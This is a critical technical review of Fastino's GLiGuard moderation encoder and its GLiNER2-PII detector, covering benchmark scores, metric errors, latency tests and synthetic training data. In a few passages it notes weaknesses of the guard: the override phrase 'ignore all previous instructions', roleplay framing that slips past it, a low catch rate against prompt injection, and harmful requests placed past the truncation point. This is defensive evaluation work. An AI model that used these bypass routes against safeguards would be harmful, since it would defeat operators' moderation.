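| LlamaGuard4 12B | 82.5 | 72.4 | 70.8 | 80.3 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 69.6 | 68.8 | 66.5 | 71.2 |

In the launch post, Newhauser and Zaratiana write that no other model reaches a comparable F1 at a similar size. That is true of the models they chose for comparison, which are all at least 23 times bigger than GLiGuard. But the small Qwen3Guard reaches a comparable F1 at twice GLiGuard's size, so the claim holds only if that doesn't count as similar. The scores suggest that decoders don't need billions of parameters to do well on these benchmarks either, though an encoder may still be much faster.

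Fastino's table also reports only Qwen3Guard's strict-mode scores. Qwen3Guard sorts texts into safe, unsafe and "controversial". Strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. In loose mode, the 8-billion-parameter version rises from 68.8 to 81.3 on OpenAI Moderation, which would leave GLiGuard last on that benchmark. That version's prompt average rises slightly, to 89.1, and its response average falls to 82.5, just below GLiGuard's.

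The gap between the two modes also partly reflects how the benchmarks are labeled. The Qwen team found that OpenAI Moderation has permissive labels and the original Aegis dataset has strict ones, so a guard that suits one tends to score poorly on the other. WildGuard fits Aegis well but flags too much on OpenAI Moderation. GLiGuard was trained on WildGuard's data, so a stricter definition of harm probably explains part of its low score on OpenAI Moderation, though that score still matters to an operator whose policy is closer to OpenAI's.

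### Which F1?

Newhauser and Zaratiana say that all their results are macro-averaged F1, "following the standard protocol established by WildGuard". Rao and colleagues say only that they report F1. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026), a paper on another small guard, lists the same WildGuard scores as F1 for the harmful class alone. The copied scores are therefore very likely harmful-class F1, while GLiGuard's own are supposedly macro-averaged.

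Harmful-class F1 and macro-averaged F1 can differ a lot. Suppose that 20 of 100 responses are harmful, and a guard catches 14 of them but wrongly flags 8 safe ones. Its F1 for the harmful class is 66.7. Its F1 for the safe class is 91.1, because it gets 72 of the 80 safe responses right. The macro average is 78.9, which is 12 points higher than the harmful-class score for the same verdicts. When most texts are harmful, macro-averaging usually lowers the score.

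But at least one of GLiGuard's scores, its 97.7 on SimpleSafetyTests, can't be an ordinary macro average. Every prompt in that benchmark is harmful, so a guard that labels even one of them safe gets an F1 of 0 for the safe class and a macro average below 50.

That number is strange even as harmful-class F1, because with 100 harmful prompts, a guard that catches 95 scores 97.4, one that catches 96 scores 98.0, and no score in between is possible. All six rivals' scores match a whole number of prompts. Fastino may have used a different copy of the test or averaged several runs. Either way, its description of the metric is wrong for this benchmark, and the published scores don't show which formula it used for the other eight benchmarks.

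### Fastino's analysis of the errors

Newhauser and Zaratiana manually inspected some of GLiGuard's mistakes on the five prompt benchmarks. Many false alarms came from trigger words, such as "punish" or "burn it down", in prompts with no harmful intent. GLiGuard also flagged very short texts like "Her email inbox." and harmless requests that opened with "ignore all previous instructions", a phrase typical of jailbreaks.

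Some of the harmful prompts GLiGuard missed set the request within a long story or a role for the chatbot to play. Others implied harm without naming it, or presented a request for persuasive misinformation as an ordinary writing task. The fictional framing is the most worrying because "roleplay bypass" is one of the 11 jailbreak strategies that Fastino trained GLiGuard to recognise.

Newhauser and Zaratiana argue that many of the apparent errors are faults in the benchmarks. Some of their examples are convincing. One benchmark labels a request for a hit man as safe, and another labels a request for Frodo Baggins's driving licence number as unsafe. Aegis 2.0's annotators marked fragments such as "Are you doing well today?" as unsafe because of the surrounding conversation, which GLiGuard never received. Other research supports the general point. Rao and colleagues' annotators often disagreed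 about what was harmful, and the Qwen team found conflicting policies across datasets.

Fastino's researchers go too far in concluding that GLiGuard is better than its scores suggest. They don't say how many labels they dispute, and they knew what their own model had answered when they judged its mistakes. They also reviewed only errors, so they would have missed cases where a wrong label gave GLiGuard credit for a wrong answer. To correct a score, someone would have to relabel a random sample that included answers marked correct.

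Rival models are scored against the same faulty labels, yet NemoGuard and ShieldGemma both score above 80 on OpenAI Moderation, so bad labels can't explain GLiGuard's 69. They are an even weaker explanation for its score on XSTest, which the error analysis doesn't cover. Rao and colleagues kept only responses their annotators agreed on, and WildGuard scores 94.7 on them. Newhauser and Zaratiana themselves say, in discussing the override rules, that the harm task sometimes reacts to surface cues on this benchmark. Turning the harm override off raises GLiGuard's score by only 0.7 points, so the safety task must have much the same problem.

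### Later tests of Fastino's model

The Qwen team tested its models on 14 public and in-house English benchmarks, five of which Fastino didn't use. One of the five is the response half of WildGuardTest, an odd omission given that Fastino used the prompt half. Another is ToxicChat, a set of prompts that real people sent to a chatbot.

Superlinked's *gliguard LLMGuardrails 300M*, a product page from a company that hosts models, gives GLiGuard an F1 of 57.6 on ToxicChat. In the Qwen team's results, LlamaGuard4 scores 51.3, and the other five models Fastino compares with GLiGuard score between 68.9 and 75.6. If the figures are comparable, GLiGuard does much worse on real users' prompts than its average of 87.7 suggests.

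These results may not be comparable. Superlinked's sample code asks only for the safety task, so its test may not have used the harm override. The same page gives IBM's Granite Guardian a score of 24.7, which is low enough to raise doubts about the setup. Still, Superlinked's test is one of very few measurements of GLiGuard by anyone outside Fastino, and it points to a kind of text that Fastino's benchmarks mostly lack.

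A second outside test covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for a chatbot in its input. Hugging Face user clallier ran GLiGuard's safety task on 2,360 prompts from three injection datasets (*GLIGuard LLMGuardrails Prompt Safety LoRA Adapter*). GLiGuard's precision was 88.9%, but it caught only 47.1% of the attacks. After a short fine-tuning run on 21,203 prompts from the same datasets, it caught 97.9%.

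Injected instructions aren't always harmful requests, so detecting them differs slightly from what GLiGuard's safety task was trained to do. GLiGuard's "prompt injection" label belongs to its jailbreak task, which neither clallier's test nor Fastino's best-scoring rule uses. An operator worried about injection would have to turn that task on and accept more false alarms. The fine-tuned model would probably score below 97.9% on other data, because its test prompts came from the same three collections as its training prompts.

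### LeanGuard and guards that reason

Some recent guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. To test whether this helps, Na trained two copies of the same one-billion-parameter decoder on 127,465 conversations that include both verdicts and written reasoning. One copy was trained to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and the other to give only the verdict. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without.

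Na then trained a 395-million-parameter encoder on the verdicts and released it in June 2026 as LeanGuard. It averages 82.90, against 82.05 and 82.50 for the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of GuardReasoner, a reasoning guard. Na didn't test GLiGuard, and these averages can't be compared with GLiGuard's 82.7 on responses because they include refusal detection.

LeanGuard independently supports Fastino's view that guarding is a classification problem and that an encoder is enough for it. Na cautions that the encoder's small lead over the decoder doesn't prove that encoders are better, because the encoder had newer pretraining. Na also suggests that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. LeanGuard's tests include all of Fastino's benchmarks except Aegis 2.0, so the same doubt applies to GLiGuard's results.

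When Na randomly flipped 10% of LeanGuard's training labels, its F1 fell by less than a point, and with 30% flipped it fell by about 2.5 points. GLiGuard's GPT-4 labels for harmful responses differed from human labels in 18% of audited cases, and Na's result suggests this may have lowered its accuracy only slightly. But GPT-4's mistakes are unlikely to be random, and a model can learn to repeat consistent mistakes.

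Na also found that models with nearly equal F1 can differ widely in practice, where operators often need to keep false alarms very rare. With the threshold set so that only 1% of harmless texts raised an alarm, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Fastino has published only F1 scores for GLiGuard on its benchmarks, at a fixed threshold, and these don't show how well it would perform under such a limit.

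### The other GLiGuard

Minko and colleagues also call their model GLiGuard, short for GLiNER Guard. Hugging Face lists its three versions, which have 145, 147 and 209 million parameters, under the name "hivetrace". Each version detects personal data as well as harmful text. Fastino didn't make this model, but all three versions use the GLiNER2 architecture, and the largest is a fine-tuned copy of Fastino's multilingual GLiNER2 model. A score reported for "GLiGuard" could therefore belong to either Fastino's model or this one.

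Minko and colleagues tested their models on prompts and responses from Aegis 2.0 and PolyGuard, a multilingual benchmark, and on StrongReject, a set of strongly harmful requests. Their largest model averages 76.9, compared with 80.9 for WildGuard. The general-purpose multilingual GLiNER2 scores 66.6, so safety training added about ten points.

Fastino's GLiGuard and the three versions of GLiNER Guard have only one test in common, the Aegis 2.0 prompts. GLiGuard scores 85.2 on it, while the GLiNER Guard versions score about 80. The comparison is rough because different teams tested the two models.

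GLiNER Guard is much weaker on responses than on prompts. On PolyGuard, its largest version scores 71.7 for prompts and 58.9 for responses. Minko and colleagues attribute this to the limits of compact encoders with short context windows, and they suggest passing uncertain cases to a larger model. Fastino's GLiGuard has a similar gap if its SafeRLHF score is excluded. LeanGuard shows that a small encoder can perform competitively on benchmarks that include responses, so the cause may lie in the training data as much as in the architecture.

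Their results also include strong guard models that Fastino didn't compare with GLiGuard. The 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard has the highest average, 86.4, and OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-SafeGuard is second at 83.3. WildGuard, which is roughly level with GLiGuard on prompts, is 5.5 points behind YuFeng-XGuard.

Newer papers haven't filled this gap. *UniGuard* (October 2026) presents a guard with 0.6 billion parameters and compares it with the small Qwen3Guard and others, but not with GLiGuard. *PGuard* (November 2026) also leaves out GLiGuard, using YuFeng-XGuard, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard, PolyGuard and LlamaGuard4 as its general-purpose text guards.

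## Speed, size and running the models

GLiGuard is much faster than the guards Fastino timed it against, but how much faster depends mostly on how many tokens the other guard generates and what software it runs on. Decoders that output their verdict in a single token come much closer to GLiGuard's speed.

### Why writing a verdict takes longer

A decoder handles a request in two stages. The first, called prefill, is a single forward pass over the whole prompt, which is quick because a GPU can work on all the tokens at once. The decoder then writes its answer, running another pass for each further token.

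The GPU also has to read the model's weights from memory again for every pass. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at 16-bit precision, and the NVIDIA A100 that Fastino used reads about 2,000 GB a second. Reading the weights therefore takes about 8 milliseconds (ms) per token, so a verdict of a dozen tokens takes roughly 100 ms even with perfect software.

GLiGuard needs only one pass and generates no text. Extra labels make its input longer but don't add passes, so they slow it down much less than they slow older encoder classifiers that run once per label. *GLiNER2* (2025) reports that, on an ordinary processor, one such classifier took 1.7 seconds with 5 labels and 6.8 seconds with 20, while GLiNER2 took 130 and 163 ms. Four times as many labels added 25% to GLiNER2's time, so Newhauser and Zaratiana are nearly right when they write in the launch post that checking more safety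 dimensions adds no latency.

### The A100 test

Newhauser and Zaratiana timed GLiGuard and three decoders on one A100. They measured latency, the time to process a single text, at text lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens. They also measured throughput, the number of texts processed per second, for batches of 1 to 16 texts of 256 tokens each.

| Model | Latency, 64 tokens | Latency, 256 tokens | Latency, 1,024 tokens | Texts/s, batch of 1 | Texts/s, batch of 4 | Texts/s, batch of 16 |
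|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 426 ms | 428 ms | 486 ms | 2.5 | 8.2 | 19 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 421 ms | 428 ms | 454 ms | 2.35 | 2.34 | 2.33 |
| ShieldGemma-27B | 85 ms | 138 ms | 314 ms | 11.3 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| GLiGuard | 26 ms | 32 ms | 73 ms | 34 | 133 | 253 |

The "up to 16 times faster" figure compares GLiGuard with Qwen3Guard-8B at the settings that suit GLiGuard best. GLiGuard's throughput lead peaks at 16.2 times with batches of 4, and its latency lead falls from 16.6 times at 64 tokens to less than 7 times at 1,024.

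Qwen3Guard-8B takes only 14% longer on a text 16 times as long, so it must spend nearly all its time generating its verdict. The 4-billion-parameter version is no faster, although the GPU has half as many weights to fetch. This is probably because both versions have 36 layers and the software takes a fixed amount of time to launch each layer's operations for every token. In that case, better software could remove much of the 426 ms.

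ShieldGemma-27B writes only "Yes" or "No", and on short texts it takes a fifth as long as Qwen3Guard-8B despite being more than three times the size. It takes 3.3 times as long as GLiGuard at 64 tokens and 4.3 times as long at 1,024. Batching widens the gap, because a 27-billion-parameter model soon uses up the GPU's computing power. At a batch size of 16, GLiGuard processes 13 times as many texts per second as ShieldGemma-27B. An operator would therefore gain more from GLiGuard when working through a large backlog than when checking a single user's message.

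Some of the numbers look wrong. Qwen3Guard-4B is no faster with batching, while the larger Qwen3Guard model becomes almost eight times faster, so the test may have processed the 4B model's texts one at a time. ShieldGemma's throughput of 11.3 texts per second equals 88 ms per text, but its latency for texts of the same length is 138 ms. For the other models, the two measurements agree to within about 10%.

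It's also unclear how many labels GLiGuard had to score. The full schema for prompts has 29 labels, which take up more than 64 tokens by themselves, so either the quoted lengths leave out the schema or the test used a shorter schema.

### Faster software for decoders

Fastino ran the decoders with the standard text-generation function in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Companies with heavy traffic often use a dedicated serving engine such as vLLM, which reduces the overhead per token and groups requests as they arrive. If an engine brought Qwen3Guard-8B close to the 100 ms estimated above for a dozen-token verdict, GLiGuard's lead on short texts would shrink from 16 times to about 4. That is only an estimate, but measurements of other decoders also suggest that 426 ms is slow:

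- Minko and colleagues timed single requests on an A100. WildGuard took 744 ms, the 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard took 51 ms, and the multilingual GLiNER2 took 21 ms. YuFeng-XGuard is fast because its first token already names the risk category, as *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) explains, and an explanation follows only if the operator wants one.
- *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard that writes one token, "allow" or "block", on a specially tuned serving system. Its median latency was 19 to 25 ms at 5 to 50 requests per second.
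- *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports 24 to 52 ms for 256-token prompts and 31 to 98 ms for 1,024-token prompts. These are decoders with up to 27 billion parameters, making one-pass decisions on vLLM. They ran on an H200, a much faster GPU than the A100.

A decoder could therefore match GLiGuard's 26 to 73 ms, though it may need a more expensive GPU. Guards that write longer answers can also save time. The system in *Protect* (2025) acts as soon as the verdict is complete, while the model is still writing its explanation.

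A serving engine running a decoder guard can also process the guard's instructions once and reuse the result, since they are usually the same for every request. *Persona Guardrail* lists this among the reasons for its speed. GLiGuard has to process its whole schema again for each request because the hidden state of every label depends on the text. Minko and colleagues built a version of their GLiNER Guard that encodes labels separately and can store the results, but this saved only 1 ms per request.

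Better software also speeds up encoders, though by less. When Minko and colleagues sent many simultaneous requests to the multilingual GLiNER2, it returned 84 responses per second with PyTorch, the library Fastino used for GLiGuard, and 123 with NVIDIA's TensorRT. The median wait was 1.2 seconds with PyTorch and 0.74 seconds with TensorRT, compared with 21 ms for a request sent alone. Most of the delay on a busy server comes from queueing, so throughput matters more than the latency of a single request.

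One-token decoders are fast, which also weakens the case for a cascade, in which a small encoder checks every prompt and passes uncertain cases to a larger model. In one of Minko and colleagues' setups, the encoder passed 43% of prompts to YuFeng-XGuard. F1 on PolyGuard prompts rose from 66.2 to 77.4, but YuFeng-XGuard alone scored 85.8. Based on their single-request timings, the cascade would take about 42 ms per prompt on average (20 + 0.43 × 51), only 9 ms less than sending every prompt to YuFeng-XGuard. A cascade would save far more time if its second stage were a slow decoder like WildGuard.

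### GLiGuard has about 208 million parameters

Fastino says GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters, and the model's name on Hugging Face ends in "300M". Newhauser and Zaratiana also describe it as a 0.3 billion parameter model, but Hugging Face's own count on the same page is 0.2 billion. Superlinked lists 208 million.

The file sizes agree with the lower figure. GLiGuard was fine-tuned from Fastino's *gliner2-base-v1*, whose weights take up 834 MB. At 4 bytes per parameter, that is about 208 million parameters, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change that number. Fastino also lists the English GLiNER2.5, which uses the same DeBERTa-v3-base encoder, at 194 million.

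The 0.3B figure is right for GLiNER2-PII, whose multilingual encoder has 278 million parameters. This encoder has more parameters than GLiGuard's because its vocabulary table covers many languages. The layers that do most of the computing are the same size in both encoders.

Fastino's mistake understates how much smaller GLiGuard is than other models. The figure "23 to 90 times its size" comes from dividing 7 and 27 billion by 0.3 billion, but GLiGuard has 208 million parameters, so the range is about 34 to 130 times. The smallest Qwen3Guard, which nearly matches GLiGuard's accuracy averages, is almost three times its size rather than twice.

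GLiGuard's small size may be a more dependable advantage than its speed, because serving software can't reduce the memory a decoder's weights need. At 16-bit precision, GLiGuard's weights need about 0.4 GB, while ShieldGemma-27B's need 54 GB, more than most single GPUs have.

### What it takes to run them

Both models have an Apache 2.0 licence and run on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips or CPUs through a Python package called gliner2. GLiGuard's model card describes it as "CPU-first", but Fastino's speed test used only an A100 GPU. The closest evidence for its speed on CPUs is GLiNER2's 130 to 163 ms, measured with fewer labels than GLiGuard's full schema has. Superlinked measured a median of 55 ms for GLiGuard on an L4, a cheaper data-centre GPU.

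Customers can also call the models through Fastino's servers. Pioneer's documentation shows how to do this for GLiNER2-PII through an OpenAI-compatible API. Using Fastino's servers saves customers from setting up their own, but it means sending unredacted personal data to another company, which many buyers of a PII detector are trying to avoid.

Long texts are a bigger practical problem. Superlinked lists a maximum of 512 tokens for GLiGuard, and the schema uses up some of them. Fastino timed the model on 1,024-token inputs, so it can process longer texts, but Fastino's accuracy results don't show how well it does on them. If the software cuts off long prompts, an attacker can put a harmful request at the end, where the guard won't see it. Splitting the prompt into chunks avoids this but gives the guard more chances to raise a false alarm.

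Fastino Labs acknowledges in its GLiNER2.5 announcement that GLiNER2 users had to write their own code to split long documents. GLiNER2.5 accepts up to 4,096 words and includes tools for splitting longer documents.

Other developers have adapted both models to run without PyTorch. DanKau converted GLiGuard for a data-security company's Java service and compared the converted model with the original on 94 test cases. The two models' labels matched in every case, and their scores were within 0.05 of each other.

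The Hugging Face user mlboydaisuke converted GLiNER2-PII for Macs and iPhones. On an iPhone 17 Pro, the model takes about 1.8 seconds to load and then 22 to 32 ms per text, with no data leaving the phone. The iPhone files take up 823 MB. To fit the phone's hardware, the conversion has a fixed input size of 256 tokens, 96 words and 16 labels. Searching for all 42 types of personal data would therefore take three runs per text, and a long document would have to be split.

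### One model for both jobs

In July 2026, Fastino released GLiNER2-Guardrails-PII-Multi, which moderates text and finds personal data with a single set of weights. GLiNER Guard had already combined the two jobs in May. Fastino trained its version on expanded forms of the GLiGuard and GLiNER2-PII datasets and released it under Apache 2.0. Fastino Labs reports these average F1 scores, all out of 100:

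| Task | Original model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 87.7 | 87.4 |
| Harmful responses | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| Personal data | 47.1 | 47.2 |

The averages are almost unchanged, but the merged model misses more personal data. Its recall is 7.5 points lower on legal texts and 5.6 points lower on medical ones, while its precision is 1.4 points higher on legal texts and 2.8 points higher on medical ones. F1 hardly changes because it depends more on the lower of the two scores, which here is precision.

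This is a poor trade for redaction. Fastino Labs suggests adjusting the confidence threshold, which could recover some of the recall while producing more false alarms. The model card's claim of "no regression" is true of the average F1 but not of recall.

Fastino Labs lists seven languages for both jobs: English, French, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese and Dutch. But the moderation scores come from the same nine English benchmarks as GLiGuard's, so they don't measure how well the model moderates text in the other six languages.

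The model card also names the English gliner2-base-v1 as the starting point. That is probably a mistake, because the merged model has 0.3 billion parameters and gliner2-base-v1 has 208 million. The multilingual GLiNER2 is a better fit.

Fastino says the merged model roughly halves both latency and memory use compared with running the two originals in turn. The memory saving is closer to 40%, because GLiGuard is the smaller of the two originals. Halving the latency requires running the moderation and PII tasks together in one schema. The model card's example of a combined pipeline instead calls the model twice, once to moderate the text and once to find personal data, so a developer who copies it saves memory but still runs two passes.

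## How GLiNER2-PII finds personal data and what it was trained on

GLiGuard gives each label one score for the whole text. Masking personal data also requires locating it, so GLiNER2-PII scores each label against many short stretches of the text. It was trained to recognise 42 kinds of personal data using 4,910 documents that a large language model wrote and annotated, and nobody checked the annotations by hand.

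### Scoring every short span

The input looks much like GLiGuard's. In the format that *GLiNER2* describes, an E token comes before each type of entity, just as an L token comes before each of GLiGuard's labels. With two types and the sentence "John works in Paris", the input is:

> P *entities* E *person* E *location* (separator) *John works in Paris*

One forward pass produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. The hidden state at each E token represents one entity type. The model then builds a similar list for every candidate span, which is any run of neighbouring words up to a maximum length. A four-word sentence has up to ten candidate spans: four single words, three pairs, two runs of three words and the whole sentence.

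To compare a span with a type, the model multiplies their representations entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives the dot product. The sigmoid function then turns the dot product into a probability, as it does with GLiGuard's harm scores.

Ten spans and two types give 20 probabilities. The software returns every span whose probability is above a threshold, normally 0.5, and can include the span's position and probability, called the confidence. "John" should score above the threshold as a person and "Paris" as a location, while "works in" should score below it for both types.

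GLiNER2 usually considers spans of up to about twelve words. With a twelve-word limit, a 100-word text has 1,134 candidate spans, and checking each one for all 42 types means computing 47,628 probabilities. This is still fast because the encoder, which does most of the computing, runs only once.

Each probability is independent of the others, so one span can get several labels. Marino, for example, is both an Italian surname and a town near Rome. If its dot product is 1.4 with "last name" and −0.2 with "city", the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.45. At a threshold of 0.5 the software returns only "last name", and at 0.4 it returns both labels. If the user masks both types, the extra label makes no difference because the same characters are masked.

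The released model has an additional step before the comparison. SemplificaAI's converted copy, *GLiNER2 Privacy-Filter PII Multi (ONNX Fragmented & IOBinding)*, first passes the label representations through a small recurrent network. *GLiNER2* describes this kind of step only for structured records, where it keeps one product's price separate from another's.

GLiNER2-PII may also ignore capital letters. According to SecuPi's *GLiNER2.5 base-v1 (ONNX)*, a converted copy of the newer base model, the GLiNER2 input format converts text to lower case. If GLiNER2-PII's software does the same, the model can use only context to distinguish the surname Baker from the occupation.

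### Labels in the input or in the weights

OpenAI's Privacy Filter also processes a text in one pass, but it is a token classifier with a fixed list of labels. It gives each token one of 33 tags. Each of its eight categories has four tags, for the beginning, inside and end of an item and for an item of a single token, and one more tag covers everything that isn't personal data. The list is fixed because each tag has its own output in the last layer, as in older entity-recognition models.

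In GLiNER2-PII, a label is only text in the input, so the 42 PII types have no outputs of their own. The vocabulary table for many languages is a better explanation for the encoder's large file than the "wider classification head (42 PII labels)" that SemplificaAI gives as a partial reason.

With token tags, an item can be any length and can start or end inside a word, because tokens are often pieces of words. But a model that gives each token only one tag can't mark a surname both as a surname and as part of a full name.

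Labels in the input are especially useful when the list of types isn't settled. *AAbAAC* (2026), a study of information extraction from texts on autoimmune disease, used the first GLiNER partly for this reason. It also warns that a label's wording may affect the results, so "autoantigen" may work better or worse than "autoantibody target". Similarly, "surname" could give different results from "last_name", the label used in Fastino's training data. GLiNER2 lets users add a short description to each label, which could help with an organisation's own types, such as staff numbers.

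Fastino's advice on custom labels is inconsistent. In the launch post, Newhauser and Zaratiana write that the model adapts to any custom schema without retraining, but according to Pioneer's documentation, users should pass a subset of the 42 supported types. Following the documentation is safer because those are the types the model was fine-tuned on.

### The 42 types

| Group | Types |
|---|---|
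| Person (6) | Person, full name, first name, middle name, last name, date of birth |
| Contact and location (8) | Country, state or region, city, postal code, address, street address, phone number, email |
| Government and tax (7) | Tax ID, tax number, government ID, national ID number, license number, driver's license number, passport number |
| Banking and payment (8) | IBAN, account number, bank account, routing number, payment card, card number, card CVV, card expiry |
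| Digital identity (4) | Username, IP address, account ID, sensitive account ID |
| Secrets and credentials (5) | Password, secret, API key, access token, recovery code |
| Sensitive dates (4) | Sensitive date, document date, expiration date, transaction date |

Some of the overlap is deliberate. Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, who wrote the technical report on GLiNER2-PII, included broad types such as "person" and "payment card" for users who want to mask everything of that kind, and narrow ones such as "card CVV" for users who want to mask only specific details. They don't explain the difference between other pairs that are hard to tell apart, such as "tax ID" and "tax number" or "bank account" and "account number", and a user who asks for all 42 types may get the same digits back under several labels.

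The list has no type for medical conditions or vehicle registrations, so a hospital that wants to hide diagnoses would have to add its own label and test how well it works.

### Nested spans and two masking policies

Because the types exist at different levels of detail, one span can lie inside another. Take this invented sentence:

> Sofia Marino sent files.example/q3?token=k7Qx92 to the auditors.

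The web address contains an access token, which lets anyone who has it open the file. A full annotation would include these spans, and two organisations could use them differently:

| Text | Characters | Type | Broad policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofia Marino | 1–12 | Full name | Mask | Keep |
| Marino | 7–12 | Last name | Already covered | Mask |
| files.example/q3?token=k7Qx92 | 19–47 | Web address | Mask | Keep |
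| k7Qx92 | 42–47 | Access token | Already covered | Mask |

The broad policy produces "[FULL NAME] sent [WEB ADDRESS] to the auditors." This suits a company passing documents to outsiders. The narrow policy produces "Sofia [LAST NAME] sent files.example/q3?token=[ACCESS TOKEN] to the auditors." A support team could still see which file Sofia sent, but nobody could use the token to open it.

Zaratiana and colleagues use a URL with a token inside it as an example of nesting, but "web address" isn't one of the 42 types. A user with the broad policy would have to add the label.

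The narrow policy has a more basic problem. GLiNER2 predicts only whole-word spans, as *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) points out. If the software treats the URL as one word, no candidate span covers only the token, so training can't make the model return it by itself. If the software splits the URL at punctuation marks, the token becomes a candidate. Newhauser and Zaratiana write in the launch post that the model can find an API key inside a URL, but neither the post nor the technical report explains how the software splits text into words. Anyone who needs this feature would have to test it on their own URLs.

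Spans also have to be continuous. *PrionNER* (2026), a study of medical papers on prion disease, found that its GLiNER-based system could represent nested and overlapping items but not an item split into separate pieces. In "Anna and Peter Schmidt", the model can return "Anna" as a first name and "Peter Schmidt" as a full name, but not "Anna Schmidt".

The short redaction function in Fastino's model card can mask text incorrectly even when the model has found all the personal data. It searches the text for each value instead of using the positions from the model. As written, it finds only the first occurrence, so a name that appears twice would stay visible the second time. It also replaces overlapping spans one by one without adjusting their positions, so requesting both full names and last names would garble the output.

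### How Pioneer generated the training texts

Pioneer's data generator started from the list of 42 types and a plain-language description of the task. It used the list to derive rules about how many types a text should contain, which ones to leave out, and which ones to include at least once. It derived rules about the document, such as its type, locale and tone, from the description. For each example, it put a sample of these rules into a prompt for a large language model, which returned a text and its annotations.

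One such request might contain these instructions:

- Write a support ticket in Dutch from a customer in Belgium, in an informal and impatient tone.
- Include six types of personal data, with at least one access token.
- Leave out payment cards and bank accounts.
- List each item of personal data with its type. Copy the exact characters, without field names such as "Tel:".

The next request might be for a formal German invoice with an IBAN and no phone number. Rules about what to leave out are useful because without them a language model might put a name, an email address and a phone number in every document. A detector trained on those documents could learn that all three always appear together.

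The finished texts include chat logs, invoices, medical records and files of login details. They are in English, French, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese and Dutch, and some mix languages. Fastino's model card lists 129,951 mentions of personal data, or 26.5 per text. The count is partly inflated by nesting, since one full name can count three times, but the texts still contain far more mentions than most emails do.

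The training texts may contain too few harmless lookalikes, such as a company with a founder's name. Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) call such examples essential for teaching a model when not to flag something in *Pioneer Agent*, the paper on Fastino's agent. Zaratiana and colleagues don't mention any lookalikes in the PII data, or any texts without personal data. A lack of such texts could be one reason GLiNER2-PII marks too many words as names, a weakness they acknowledge.

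Fastino's descriptions of the generator are inconsistent. The model card names a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, while the launch post refers to "multiple large language models". The report describes it only as a large frontier model. Both the report and the model card give a temperature of 0.01. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0.01 the model nearly always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt produces nearly the same text every time, and almost all the variety has to come from the sampled rules.

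A language model asked to invent an Italian customer may keep choosing the same few names, and a detector could memorise them instead of learning how names appear in context. To prevent this, Atreja and colleagues set a rule for Pioneer's entity-recognition data that no value may appear more than two or three times. The PII report cites their paper for its data framework but doesn't say whether Fastino applied this rule.

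The dataset's 4,910 texts are far more than the 100 to 200 examples Pioneer typically aims for in this kind of task, but far fewer than the roughly 100,000 synthetic records behind NVIDIA's *gliner PII*. GLiNER2-PII builds on the original GLiNER2, which had already learned extraction from 254,334 examples annotated by GPT-4o, including synthetic emails, text messages and banking records.

The technical report gives no fine-tuning settings and doesn't mention whether Fastino shuffled the order of the labels, as it did for GLiGuard. GLiNER2's training software leaves shuffling off by default. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* describes an attempt to adapt GLiNER2 to another set of labels, in which training collapsed after a few hundred updates because the order of the labels never changed.

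### Why synthetic data, and what can go wrong

Newhauser and Zaratiana say they used synthetic data because real documents are difficult to share and the public datasets are too small, too narrow or already part of other models' training data, which makes a fair comparison difficult. NVIDIA's researchers had turned to synthetic data before Fastino called its own "the core breakthrough". *Nemotron PII* (Steier, Manoel and colleagues, 2025) presents a fully synthetic dataset as a way around the difficulty of training safely on emails, chat logs and clinical notes.

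Synthetic data also takes much less work to annotate. Someone has to read every line of a real document to find the personal data, but a model that invents a passport number already has the information needed to label it.

The annotations can still be wrong. For example, if the generator ends an email with a signature but doesn't list the name in it, training penalises the detector for finding that name. The generator might also label the same kind of number as a tax ID in one text and a tax number in another. A simple program can check that every listed value occurs in the text, but not that the list is complete or the types are right.

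Zaratiana and colleagues acknowledge that no human annotators validated the data. Even a small audit would have helped. For WildGuardTrain, people checked 500 items, which was enough to estimate how often they disagreed with GPT-4's labels. GLiNER2-PII has no such estimate, so nobody can say how many of its mistakes come from the training labels.

The detector may also have learned patterns specific to the generator's text. Language models tend to write tidy documents in which phone numbers have a standard format and follow a phrase that identifies them. Real records have typos, badly scanned pages and unlabeled numbers. The rules about document type and tone add variety, but only of kinds that the pipeline inferred from the task description. All seven languages are Western European, and Fastino hasn't measured how the model performs on other scripts or on documents from outside Europe.

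### Start and end points in GLiNER2.5

GLiNER2 only scores spans of up to about twelve words, which is too short for some personal data. The invented address "Flat 12, Linden Court, 48 Old Station Road, Little Harden, Wiltshire SN99 4ZZ, United Kingdom" has 15 words even without counting the commas, so at best GLiNER2 returns it in pieces. Users can raise the limit, but then the model has to represent and score more spans for every text, including those with no long items.

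For each label, GLiNER2.5, the August 2026 base model, scores the words as possible starts and ends, combines the promising ones into pairs, and scores those pairs instead of going through all the spans. SecuPi's copy keeps up to 192 pairs per label. The sigmoid and threshold then work as before.

A text of 4,096 words has about 8.4 million possible spans. GLiNER2's twelve-word limit would cut that to about 49,000, but each span would still need its own representation in memory. Fastino Labs says removing these representations saved enough memory to train on texts of that length. Finding a 40-word clause now takes no more memory than finding a two-word name.

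The change reduces memory use and removes the limit on the length of an item. Fastino Labs says it also makes processing time grow linearly with document length, but both versions use a DeBERTa encoder, which compares every token with every other, so that part of the work grows with the square of the length. The number of spans already grows linearly in GLiNER2, by about twelve per extra word, because span length is capped.

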